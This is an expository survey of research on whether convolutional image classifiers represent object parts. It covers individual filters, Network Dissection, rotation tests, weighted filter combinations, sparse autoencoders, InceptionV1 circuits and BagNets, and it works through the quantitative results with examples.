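To find out which filters affect recognition, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set a filter's whole feature map to zero and recorded how much the score for the correct object fell, averaged over all images of that object. They counted a filter as decisive if the fall was more than twice the standard deviation across the 256 filters of layer 5.

On average, only 9 filters were decisive for a given kind of object. With every filter working, the average score for the correct object was 69.2. Switching off the decisive filters together lowered it by 48.6 points, while switching off the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8.

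About 40% of the decisive filters were ones that the annotators had matched to a part, compared with 7% of all filters. This is good evidence that filters that respond strongly to parts can matter for recognition. But 40% of the 9 decisive filters is about 4, and the average kind of object has 18 part filters, so most part filters have little individual effect on the score. Of the decisive filters, 18% matched no concept, and another 30% matched regions that have no name, such as a piece of a wheel, or a wing together with the tail next to it, so a network can evidently rely on such regions.

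The researchers also blacked out each part in the images and measured the fall in the score in the same way. For example, the wheels were by far the most important part of a bicycle, while the windows were the most important part of a bus. They then compared three properties of the 105 parts: size relative to the whole object, usefulness for recognition (the fall in the score when the part is hidden) and AP in layer 5.

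AP correlated with both size (0.7) and usefulness (0.65). Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues take this to confirm that networks learn the parts that help them recognise objects. However, size and usefulness also correlated with each other (0.87), as expected, since blacking out a horse's torso removes far more of the animal than blacking out an ear.

After controlling for size, the partial correlation for usefulness is (0.65 − 0.7 × 0.87)/√((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.87²)), or about 0.12. Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could lie anywhere from zero to a little over 0.2. So the three correlations alone give little reason to think that usefulness matters apart from size. Better evidence comes from the wheels of bicycles and motorbikes and the heads of people. These parts take up only about 20% of the object, yet they score around 60, and hiding them hurts recognition considerably.

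Large parts are easier to hit, as the first-layer scores for torsos show, so some of the correlation between part size and AP probably comes from the scoring rather than from anything the network has learned.

### The parts of a scene

Two years before that count, Zhou and colleagues had asked paid workers online to label filters in two copies of AlexNet. One was trained to recognize the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, and the other to recognize 205 kinds of scene from a collection called Places. The Places images had scene labels such as "bedroom" or "art gallery" but no labels for the objects in them.

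For each filter, the workers looked at the 60 images with the strongest responses, cropped to the region that drove the response. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and sorted the theme into one of six groups, from simple colours and lines to object parts, whole objects and scenes. They also saw three images that the filter did not respond to, to check that they were paying attention. At each layer, about 60% of the filters had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images.

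This is far more than the roughly one in five filters for which the annotators of PASCAL objects found a concept. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of images. Zhou and colleagues took each filter's strongest responses from a broad collection of 200,000 photographs, which includes dogs for a dog-face filter to respond to.

The ImageNet network had more part filters than the scene network, with the largest share around layer 4. After the last pooling, 15 of its 256 filters responded to dogs and several more to parts of dogs, such as bodies and legs. Many of the ImageNet categories are dogs, and the filters largely reflect the categories the network has to tell apart.

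Detectors for whole objects were much more common in the scene network, where 141 of the 256 filters responded to some kind of object, including 15 for buildings and 6 for different types of lamp. This still fits the expectation of a build-up in stages, because objects are parts of a scene. A bed is part of a bedroom in roughly the way that a head is part of a dog.

Zhou and colleagues also counted the filters for each object and compared the counts with labelled photographs of scenes. The counts had a correlation of 0.54 with how common the object was, and 0.84 with how often it was the most informative object for identifying a scene. This supports the idea that a network develops detectors for the parts that are useful for its task. In this study the parts were objects, which can be moved around a scene more easily than legs and tails can be moved around an animal, so the result may not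 carry over to animals.

### Network Dissection

Paying people to label filters becomes impractical when a network has thousands. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with a large set of labelled images called Broden. It combines five earlier collections, including PASCAL-Part, and labels 1,197 concepts, of which 234 are parts and the rest are objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

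The method treats each filter as if it marked out a concept in the image. It first runs all the images through the network and finds, for each filter, the threshold that its responses exceed at only 0.5% of positions. It then enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold, called a mask. For each pairing of a filter with a concept, it computes a single IoU between the masks and the concept's labelled regions, using the pixels of all the images together. The filter gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

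Unlike the count on PASCAL-Part, this one needs no regressor. It also includes the background and every other kind of object, so a filter for cow heads can raise false alarms anywhere. But the threshold of 0.04 is very low, since two regions of equal area reach it when they share just under 8% of their pixels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critical review, objects that Bau and colleagues give no reason for the figure.

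However, chance alone would produce few such matches. If tails take up 0.5% of the pixels, a randomly placed mask of the same size has an IoU of about 0.0025 with them, so 0.04 is 16 times the chance level. The threshold can be too strict for very small or rare parts. Since the mask covers about 0.5% of all positions, a part that takes up only 0.01% of the pixels can't have an IoU much above 0.02, even if the mask contains every instance of it. The best matches are far above the threshold but still loose. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* gives an upper end of about 30% overlap and adds that a match does not show whether the filter plays any role in the network's decision.

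Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not how the networks rank. A count such as "this layer has 20 part detectors" therefore depends heavily on the threshold, while a comparison between two layers or two networks depends on it much less.

In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominate the first two layers, while more object and part detectors appear in layer 5. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, gives numbers for the scene-trained AlexNet, based on descriptions that people wrote and other people confirmed.

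| Confirmed description | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| All filters in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

Part filters appear only from the third layer on, and they never make up more than about 6% of a layer. The automatic labels are somewhat less reliable than descriptions written by people. In layer 5, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as a fair description of the filter's strongest responses, compared with 91% of the human descriptions.

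*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports that, in a VGG16 network trained to classify scenes, the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer include matches for 51 kinds of object and 22 parts. The number of parts was highest two layers earlier, at 25. The study used a separate program to label where each concept appears in the images, so the counts also depend on how well that program recognises parts.

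Bau and colleagues found the most distinct concepts in ResNet, a network with 152 layers, followed by VGG16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet, whereas on PASCAL-Part, scene training gave the lowest score of the fully trained AlexNets. Network Dissection counts concepts of every type, and scene networks gain mostly objects, so they can have more recognisable filters without having more part filters.

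Accuracy does not reliably predict these totals either. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales the responses in each layer during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy on scenes from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of concepts. Retraining the same network from different random starting weights hardly changed the number.

Filters can also come to detect a different concept when a network is retrained for a new task. Zhou, Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes. One filter that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls, and two other dog filters came to respond to horses and cows. Just over half of the layer-5 filters kept their original concept.

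### Single filters and random mixtures

All of these studies assume that a single filter is a sensible thing to label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already questioned this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The usual way to inspect filter i is to find the images that produce its largest responses. If φ(x) is the list of responses that a layer gives to image x, the response of filter i is ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩. Here eᵢ is a list with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a list of random numbers v, which gives a random mixture of all the filters.

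They tried this on a network for handwritten digits and on AlexNet. The images with the largest values for a random mixture of filters seemed to have as much in common as those for a single filter. They concluded that the meaning is in the layer as a whole and that individual filters are no more meaningful than random mixtures. If so, finding that a filter's nine strongest responses are all to dog faces would be poor evidence that it detects dog faces, since almost any mixture of filters would respond most strongly to a set of similar images.

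The evidence came from looking at the few images that gave each filter or mixture of filters its largest values. It included no measure of how well a filter or mixture picked out anything in the rest of the collection. A random mixture gives its largest values when several heavily weighted filters respond strongly together, and the images that cause this will probably resemble one another even if the mixture has no consistent meaning in other images.

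Bau and colleagues used labelled images to test whether single filters are more meaningful than random mixtures of filters. At each position, layer 5 of AlexNet gives 256 numbers, f(x). They multiplied these by a random rotation matrix Q, which gave 256 new numbers, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose of Q restores the original values (QᵀQf(x) = f(x)). A network that undoes the rotation before its next layer classifies every image exactly as before. If single filters were no more meaningful than random mixtures, the rotated layer should match about as many concepts as the original.

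The fully rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew as the layer turned further from its original filters. Zhou, Bau and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet, and the number of concepts fell in both.

They also checked that a network can learn from a rotated layer. After they retrained the layers above it, accuracy on scenes was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation. The layers above can therefore use the information almost equally well in either form, and accuracy does not depend on the extra concepts in the original filters.

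The results for heads illustrate why the earlier study reached the opposite conclusion. The top images for the best random mixture looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single filter's.

The rotation test is weaker evidence about part detectors than about filters in general, because the 80% figure combines all types of concept. The test also compares filters only with random mixtures, so a mixture weighted specifically to pick out tails might still do better than any single filter.

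### Larger networks and weaker responses

AlexNet is small and old, so larger networks may have clearer filters. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network with 89 million, and some versions were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

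For each unit, participants saw nine images that produced very strong responses and nine that produced very weak ones. They then chose which of two new images the unit responded to more strongly, without naming anything. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With photographs as examples, participants got about 80% right for all nine networks, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets improved the result. ConvNeXt did slightly worse than GoogLeNet.

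This makes it less likely that scale alone turns vague filters into clear ones, but it is little evidence about whether units detect parts. A unit that responds to the colour green would be easy to predict, and a good tail detector would score the same as a good grass detector.

The 80% result came from tests in which the two new images were from the extreme ends of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two versions of ResNet-50 with less extreme pairs, taking the stronger image from around the 99th percentile of responses. In a collection of a million photographs, that is still the 10,000th strongest response. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that people predicted best in the easy version did not reliably remain the best in the harder ones.

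## Parts represented by combinations of filters

The rotation test compared single filters only with random mixtures of filters. A mixture with weights chosen for one part may detect that part better than any single filter, and researchers have looked for such mixtures in several ways.

### Three parts in two filters

In a hypothetical layer with only two filters, A and B, the responses are 10 and 0 at a dog's head, 0 and 10 at its tail, 7 and 7 at a leg, and 0 and 0 on bare grass. If we rank positions by A's response, heads come first, so A would pass as a head detector. B would likewise pass as a tail detector. Neither would pass as a leg detector, because legs come second in both rankings.

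However, the sum A + B − 12 is positive only at legs. It is 2 at a leg, −2 at a head or a tail, and −12 on grass. So the layer represents legs without having a leg filter. Pooling the separate detections of A and B, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did with their sets of filters, would not find legs, because heads and tails would still rank higher than legs.

A filter that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. Filter A is a mild example because it responds strongly to heads and less strongly to legs. A weighted combination of filters that responds to one concept is called a concept direction, because we can draw each pair of filter responses as an arrow. The arrow for legs lies halfway between the arrows for heads and tails. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has filters, in overlapping directions like these.

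The overlap can cause false detections. If the dog curls up with its nose on its tail, both parts may fall on the same position. If their responses simply add, A and B both give 10, the sum comes to 8, and the layer appears to contain a leg. Superposition therefore works best when the overlapping features rarely occur together.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that a layer must represent at least some concepts with combinations of filters, because it usually has far fewer filters than the number of concepts a network may need. AlexNet's layer 5, for instance, has 256 filters, while the network sorts images into 1,000 categories. This argument doesn't show which parts a network represents this way, or whether it needs them at all. Polysemantic filters, such as the one that responded to wheels, legs and paws, are also hard to recognise by eye.

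### Clusters of response patterns

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, looked for parts in the responses of all the filters at once. Their method takes these steps:

1. Crop photographs of one kind of object, such as cars, and pass them through a VGG16 trained on ImageNet.
2. Sample positions in a layer's grid, and at each one collect the responses of all the filters into a vector. After the fourth pooling layer, this vector has 512 numbers.
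3. Divide each vector by its length, so that only the proportions between the responses count.
4. Group the vectors with k-means clustering. This algorithm starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
5. Merge clusters to get a smaller set.

Wang and colleagues call each cluster a visual concept, and they ended up with 176 for cars. To use a visual concept as a part detector, they measured how close the vector at each position was to the centre of the cluster. They needed part labels only to score the results.

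Dividing each vector by its length improves detection considerably. A leg in poor light might give responses of 3.5 and 3.5 in the two-filter layer. The sum A + B − 12 would miss it, but after the division its vector is 0.71 and 0.71, the same as for a leg with responses of 7 and 7. In a test on cars with 512 clusters, the average AP was 48 with the division and 35 without it, compared with 38 for the best single filters. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector's direction, not its length, carries the visual information.

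They tested the method on six kinds of vehicle from PASCAL3D+, a collection with marked points such as wheels and headlights. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier on the same vectors, using the part labels. The scores below are averages over the marked points.

| Object | Best single filter | Best visual concept | Classifier trained on part labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 38 | 45 | 58 |
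| Motorbike | 35 | 45 | 56 |
| Bus | 42 | 49 | 68 |
| Bicycle | 40 | 50 | 57 |
| Train | 25 | 30 | 49 |
| Aeroplane | 26 | 30 | 53 |

The visual concepts score higher on average than single filters for every vehicle, by 4 to 10 points, even though there were fewer of them to choose from. For cars, the best of 176 clusters was compared with the best of 512 filters. Single filters scored higher in some cases, including the noses of aeroplanes, where the best filter scored 41 and the best visual concept 21. The classifier scored higher than the visual concepts, so the layer contains information about parts that the clusters do not capture.

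PASCAL3D+ marks only a few points per vehicle, so Wang and colleagues also had 100 parts marked on about 10,000 images. Most gains were larger with these labels. The average rose from 36 to 53 for cars and from 23 to 39 for trains. Some of the improvement may come from the labels themselves, because the researchers defined each part as one visual pattern. One of their car parts is "front bumper and ground", which suits a method that groups similar patches but isn't what most people would call a part.

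The visual concepts also do not correspond one to one with parts. Most responded to one to three parts, usually similar-looking ones, and several could respond to the same part. For example, one responded to both the side and front windows of cars. Others responded to background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks under trains. The researchers roughly estimated that 70% of the visual concepts responded to patches that looked alike, compared with 30% of the filters.

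This is good evidence that recognisable pieces of vehicles recur as patterns across many filters. It is less informative about dogs, because vehicles are rigid and have no legs or tails. Later work used visual concepts to build voting models, which combine evidence from several parts to find an object.

### A weight for every filter

For each of the 682 concepts with pixel labels in Broden, Fong and Vedaldi used the labels to train a set of weights over the filters of a layer, then compared the weighted combination with the best single filter. Their main test network was AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

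As in Network Dissection, a filter counts as active at a position only if its response is among the top 0.5% of its responses over all the images. The predicted mask for a concept is

M(x) = σ(Σ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ]).

Here Aₖ(x) is the response of filter k, Tₖ is its threshold, and the bracket is 1 if the filter is active and 0 if not. Each active filter adds its weight wₖ, which can be negative, to the sum. The function σ maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1, and a position belongs to the mask if the result is above ½, that is, if the sum is positive. A single filter is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

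Fong and Vedaldi trained the weights on one portion of the images and computed the IoU on another. These are the shares of concepts for which the weighted combination did at least as well as the best single filter:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking out the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Deciding whether the image contains it | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

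In principle, a combination should never do worse than the best single filter, because training could always put all the weight on that filter. Combinations did worse mostly on concepts with few training images, where the weights overfitted, and on objects that cover less than 1% of the picture, which are especially hard to mark out on the coarse grids of the later layers. The decline from layer 1 to layer 5 in the first row is therefore not good evidence that concepts get their own filters in deeper layers.

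Fong and Vedaldi tested how many filters are needed to mark out a part by keeping only the filters with the largest weights in layer 5 and training new weights for those. Performance peaked with 8 filters for parts, compared with 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The researchers think that training becomes unstable with more filters, particularly for regions as small as parts, so 8 may be an underestimate. Still, the result is more consistent with parts being represented by sets of filters than with every part being spread over the whole layer.

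A good combination for a concept usually relies on filters that individually match it to some degree. Filters that had a high IoU with the concept on their own tended to receive large positive weights, and this correlation was statistically significant for 82% of the concepts in layer 5.

The best single filter is unreliable. For many images of dogs, the best dog filter had an IoU of zero, often because none of its responses reached the threshold. The weighted combination of filters for dogs gave informative masks even for images where its score was among its lowest non-zero scores.

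The IoU in this study is more lenient than the one in Network Dissection, however, because it includes only images that contain the concept. If a tail detector also fires on ropes, its score does not drop as long as the ropes are in pictures without tails. The second task, deciding whether an image contains the concept, does penalise false alarms in images without it, and combinations also did better on this task.

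Fong and Vedaldi also compared the weights for different concepts using the cosine, which is 1 for two sets of weights that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The cosine was 0.72 for "dog" and "tail", and 0.73 for "dog" and "horse". Some similarity between an animal and its parts is inevitable here, because a pixel on a dog's tail counts as both "dog" and "tail".

### Splitting one filter by position

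If one filter fires on both the head and the neck of a horse, position may be enough to separate the two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* to divide each filter into several part patterns. They represented each pattern as a node in a graph, with links to nodes in the layer above.

The method locates nodes from the top layer down. In the top layer, each node has a usual position in the image, which the method learns. In lower layers, a node's expected position depends on where the linked nodes above it were found. If μ is a node's usual position and p is the position found in the current image, the expected position of a lower node V, given a linked upper node V′, is μ(V) − μ(V′) + p(V′).

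Suppose a filter has a head node that is usually 30 pixels from the left edge and a neck node that is usually at 60. A linked node in a higher layer, for the front of the horse, is usually at 50. In a new photograph the front of the horse is at 70, which is 20 pixels further right, so the expected positions of the head and neck also move 20 pixels right, to 50 and 80. If the filter's map has peaks at 52 and 79, the first is assigned to the head and the second to the neck.

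Nobody tells the method which peaks are heads. It treats the responses in a filter's map as a mixture of bell curves, one for each node:

P(p) = Σ P(V) · P(p | V).

P(p | V) is high where position p fits what the upper nodes predict for V. An extra component accounts for responses that fit no node. In each of 20 rounds, the method estimates which node best explains each response, then adjusts the nodes' usual positions and links. Each node has links to 15 nodes above it. Zhang and colleagues used four layers of VGG16 and gave every filter 40 nodes in the lower two layers and 20 in the upper two, for a total of 61,440 nodes.

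They retrained the network to tell one kind of animal from background. Then, for birds from CUB-200-2011, they measured how much the distances from a node's position to the marked head, back and tail varied between images. Smaller variation means that the node stays on the same part. The variation averaged 0.064 of the image's diagonal for the nodes from VGG16 and 0.140 for the highest peaks of its raw filters. On two ResNets, it was about 0.085 for the nodes and about 0.13 for the filters.

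This shows that the nodes are more stable, but separating parts may not account for all of the improvement. The nodes have position built in, while a raw filter can peak anywhere in the image. A node that merely tended to peak at a certain place on the bird would also score well. The researchers also compared the 500 highest-scoring nodes with the 500 most active filters, and they had far more nodes than filters to choose from.

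A second experiment tested how well the nodes could find heads, given three marked examples for each kind of animal. An added model picked out nodes near the marked heads and used them to locate heads in new images. Across 30 kinds of animal, Zhang and colleagues' method located 39.1% of heads with an IoU of at least 0.5. The next best method, a detector trained on the same examples, located 31.9%. For dogs in PASCAL-Part, the figures were 33.8% and 18.0%, but for cows they were 8.2% and 18.7%.

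These are respectable results from three examples, though about two thirds of the dog heads failed the test. The method estimates the centre of the head but not its size, which lowers its IoU. The experiment covered only heads, so it does not show how well the nodes find legs or tails. An earlier version, *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via An Explanatory Graph* by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018), describes the graph as a rough representation of the network, not an accurate reconstruction. The later version adds that textures are still hard to separate from parts.

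### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small added network meant to undo superposition. It rewrites each vector of responses as a sum of a few features, chosen from a list longer than the number of filters. Gorton (2024) applied the method to InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*.

The autoencoder approximates a response vector x as b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ. The constant b is the same for all images, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the feature's strength, which cannot be negative. Training looks for the directions and strengths that minimise

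‖x − b − Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the approximation error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the features, so most of them stay at zero for any one vector. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The two-filter layer shows why this can recover legs. Suppose the available directions are (1, 0) for heads, (0, 1) for tails and (0.71, 0.71) for legs. The responses at a leg, 7 and 7, equal 7 units of head plus 7 units of tail, a total strength of 14. They also equal 9.9 units of leg alone. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has a smaller penalty because its total strength is lower. The same penalty can also cause errors. The curled-up dog produces responses of 10 and 10, for which the correct description, a head and a tail, has a total strength of 20, while a single leg feature has a total strength of only 14.1.

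Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as filters. She sampled images from ten equal intervals between zero and each feature's maximum response, to avoid judging features only by their strongest responses. One filter in the fifth of these layers responded to boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a feature for boundaries in general and another for fur boundaries at the same angle.

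Another filter responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder found a feature for each orientation and a third that combined both. When Gorton raised λ, the combined feature weakened and the two separate ones grew stronger, which supports her suspicion that the combined feature was a failure of the autoencoder. She also found curve detectors at orientations for which the network has no single filter. These are a real example of parts represented by combinations of filters, like the legs in the two-filter layer.

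Gorton presents these as examples, not a systematic count, and the layers she studied detect curves and boundaries, not legs or heads. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied higher layers of the same network, where part detectors are more plausible. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps a fixed number of features active instead of using a sparsity penalty. The layers consist of branches with different window sizes, and Bozoukov reports that branches specialise in certain features, which form progressively through the layers. The study describes where the features are but doesn't measure how many dog legs they detect.

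Features can also extend across branches. In an experiment on one whole layer, Gorton found that even the feature most concentrated in a single branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. An autoencoder trained on one branch therefore misses the part of a feature that lies in other branches.

### Matching features between images

If a part produces similar responses in different photographs, researchers can label it in a few photographs and find it in others by comparing the responses. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) tested this in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, using ImageNet photographs whose parts are marked pixel by pixel.

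The method matches each new photograph to a similar labelled one, preferably with the animal in the same pose. It divides the new photograph into small segments and takes the features at the centre of each segment, stacked from several layers of the network. It then finds the position in the labelled photograph with the most similar features, favouring matches whose shifts in position agree with those of other matches. Each segment takes the label at its matched position.

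With a 101-layer ResNet, the method labelled an average of 84.3% of segments correctly across 158 categories. The figure was 95.0% for sports cars and 84.1% for Walker hounds, a breed of dog. These averages give more weight to large parts, which contain more segments, so a method could label most of a hound correctly while often missing its tail. The result supports a form of the read-out claim, since the features allow reasonably reliable matching, but the choice of similar photographs and the use of position also contribute to the accuracy.

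### Networks trained without labels

AlexNet and VGG16 both learned from category labels, but combinations of filters may matter even more in networks trained without them. Fong and Vedaldi also examined AlexNets trained on other signals, such as sound or camera motion. In these networks, combining filters raised performance five- or sixfold over single filters, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels. Fong and Vedaldi take this to mean that the networks trained without labels spread concepts over more filters.

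Many newer networks of this kind are vision transformers. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and updates each vector using information from the other patches. It has no convolutional filters in its later layers, but researchers can cluster these vectors or train an autoencoder on them in the same way.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to vectors from DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels. The autoencoder's features gave competitive results on images unlike those in the training set, which suggests that they keep much of the useful information in the original vectors. The paper didn't test for parts, so it doesn't show whether DINOv2 separates a dog's head from its legs better than a convolutional network does.

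### Does the network use these combinations?

A probe added to the network can detect information that the network does not use. For example, the layers above our two filters might use only the difference A − B. This difference is 10 at a head, −10 at a tail and 0 at a leg, so legs would have no effect on later layers. The probe could still detect every leg by computing A + B − 12.

This objection applies most strongly to Net2Vec, which learns its weights from labels that the network was never given. It applies less to visual concepts and sparse autoencoders, which find recurring patterns in the responses without labels. But a recurring pattern may have no influence on the category score. Zhang and colleagues mention that a network may use hair as a cue for whether a person is smiling. One might be able to detect the mouth from such a network's responses and wrongly conclude that its decision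 depends on the mouth.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that switching off a single part filter usually has little effect, but a part represented by eight filters together could still matter a great deal.

Rathore and Tadepalli instead changed the image, blurring everything except a few segments and looking for the smallest sets of segments that kept at least 90% of the original score for the category. They used their transferred labels to turn each set into a list of parts, such as the head, wing and beak of a bird. If a bird keeps its score with only these parts visible, the network can recognise it from those regions. Other regions might also be enough, and an image often has several such sets. The test provides evidence about how important a bird's head is to the network, but not about which combination of filters, if any, represents it.

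A more direct test would remove the combination from the responses, leave the image unchanged, and run the remaining layers. Overlapping directions make this difficult. If we remove the component along the leg direction in the two-filter layer, the responses at a head change from (10, 0) to (5, −5). The score might then fall because we altered the responses to the head. With a sparse autoencoder, we can subtract only fᵢ(x)dᵢ, the contribution of the leg feature, which leaves the responses at the head unchanged as long as the leg feature is inactive there.

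None of the four studies that introduced or applied these methods, by Wang, Fong, Zhang and Gorton, measured how the category score changes when a part combination is removed. Zhang and colleagues came closest by setting to zero all responses outside the highest-scoring 10% of nodes and having a separate network draw an image from what remained. The drawings kept the animal's main features and lost much of the background. This shows that the nodes hold information about the animal's appearance, but the researchers did not pass the edited responses to the classifier.

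## Why training for classification produces some parts and not others

Training for classification lowers the loss, a single number that depends only on the scores the network gives to the categories. Any pattern that helps separate the categories can lower the loss, whether or not people have a name for it.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, looked for the small image patches that gave their networks the most evidence for each category. For the tench, a large fish, these patches often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. People who photograph a tench tend to hold it up like a trophy, so fingers are a good clue to the label even though they are not part of the fish.

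### A face, a tail and two breeds

For one photograph, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct category. A filter with response a adds wⱼa to the score of category j. The network gives category j the probability pⱼ, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. The derivative of the loss is (pⱼ − yⱼ)a with respect to the weight wⱼ, and Σⱼ(pⱼ − yⱼ)wⱼ with respect to the response a. Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

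Suppose a network is trained to separate pugs from collies, with equal numbers of photographs and a starting probability of ½ for each breed. A tail filter responds to both breeds with a = 1. Each collie photograph pushes the filter's "collie" weight up by ½ and each pug photograph pushes it down by ½, so the changes cancel. If the filter has the same weight w for both breeds, the gradient of the loss with respect to a is (½ − 1)w + ½w = 0, so training doesn't improve the filter either.

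Suppose a filter for long muzzles has an activation *a* of 1 for collies and 0 for pugs. In training, collie photographs raise the filter's "collie" weight and lower its "pug" weight. Pug photographs do not reverse these changes, because they leave both weights unchanged when *a* is 0. Once the two weights differ, the loss changes with *a*, so training makes the filter more selective.

If we add cars as a third category, the tail filter helps distinguish dogs from cars, but so do the face filters. Suppose the face filters have already cut the probability of "car" on dog photographs from 1/3 to 0.01. The gradient on the tail filter's "car" weight is proportional to this probability, so it has shrunk by the same factor.

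Real tails help a little in telling breeds apart, since a pug's tail curls and a collie's hangs. So by this argument, training should encourage tail detectors, but less strongly than face detectors. The low scores for animal tails on PASCAL-Part fit this prediction, though tails are also hard to fit boxes to, which lowers the scores.

### Dog heads in InceptionV1

The most detailed account of how a classifier builds a part detector concerns dog heads. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced circuits in InceptionV1. A circuit is a small group of filters in successive layers and the weights that connect them. ImageNet has about a hundred kinds of dog, so the researchers were not surprised to find many filters for dog features, including heads.

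In one circuit, the network uses two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Over three layers, each pathway builds up a head from features such as eyes, snouts and fur. At each step, the filters in one pathway have negative weights for those in the other, so evidence for a left-facing head counts against a right-facing one. The pathways then merge in filters that respond to a head facing either way.

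Suppose the evidence is 5 for left and 1 for right, and the negative weights make each pathway subtract the other's evidence. After the rectifier, the left pathway gives 4 and the right gives 0, so the merged filter receives 4. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts might give 3 for each direction, so both pathways would give 0. Olah and colleagues say only that the real circuit has some properties of this kind.

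The weights also show where each feature has to be. A connection between two filters is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. For filters that respond to a head with a neck, the positive weights for the head lie only on the side where the head should be. In the merging step, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts fall at the same point.

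Besides the weights, the evidence includes images generated to excite each filter as much as possible and ImageNet photographs that excite it strongly. The generated images show what can make a filter respond, while the photographs show what does in practice. Neither measures how many dog heads the merged filters miss. A more direct test would be to edit the weights and see whether the circuit changes as predicted, which Olah and colleagues left for a later article. They had stronger evidence for the curve detectors in the same network, including a version with hand-set weights that behaved much like the original.

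The researchers also picked this circuit because they found it particularly interesting, so it is weak evidence of how common such circuits are. Another filter in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A third detects cars by responding to car windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. But in the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several filters that mainly detect dogs.

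The researchers call their evidence about other networks anecdotal, and it covers only simple features such as curves. Dog heads are also an unusually favourable case, because the network has so many breeds to separate. The circuit is good evidence that training for classification can produce a detector for a part whose features are arranged in a particular way, but not that it usually does.

### Recognition from small patches

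Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised by the circuit, because a network could detect dogs more simply by looking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Brendel and Bethge had already built networks restricted to this method, called BagNets, to test how well it would work.

Brendel and Bethge built BagNets by replacing many of the 3 by 3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 filters, so that each response depends on a patch at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version. A BagNet scores every category for each patch separately and then averages the scores over the image, so the position of a patch doesn't affect the average. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

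With 17-pixel patches, the correct label was among the top five for 80.5% of ImageNet images, about the same as for AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of the image, the figure was 87.6%. Classifying ImageNet photographs therefore requires little information about how the patches are arranged.

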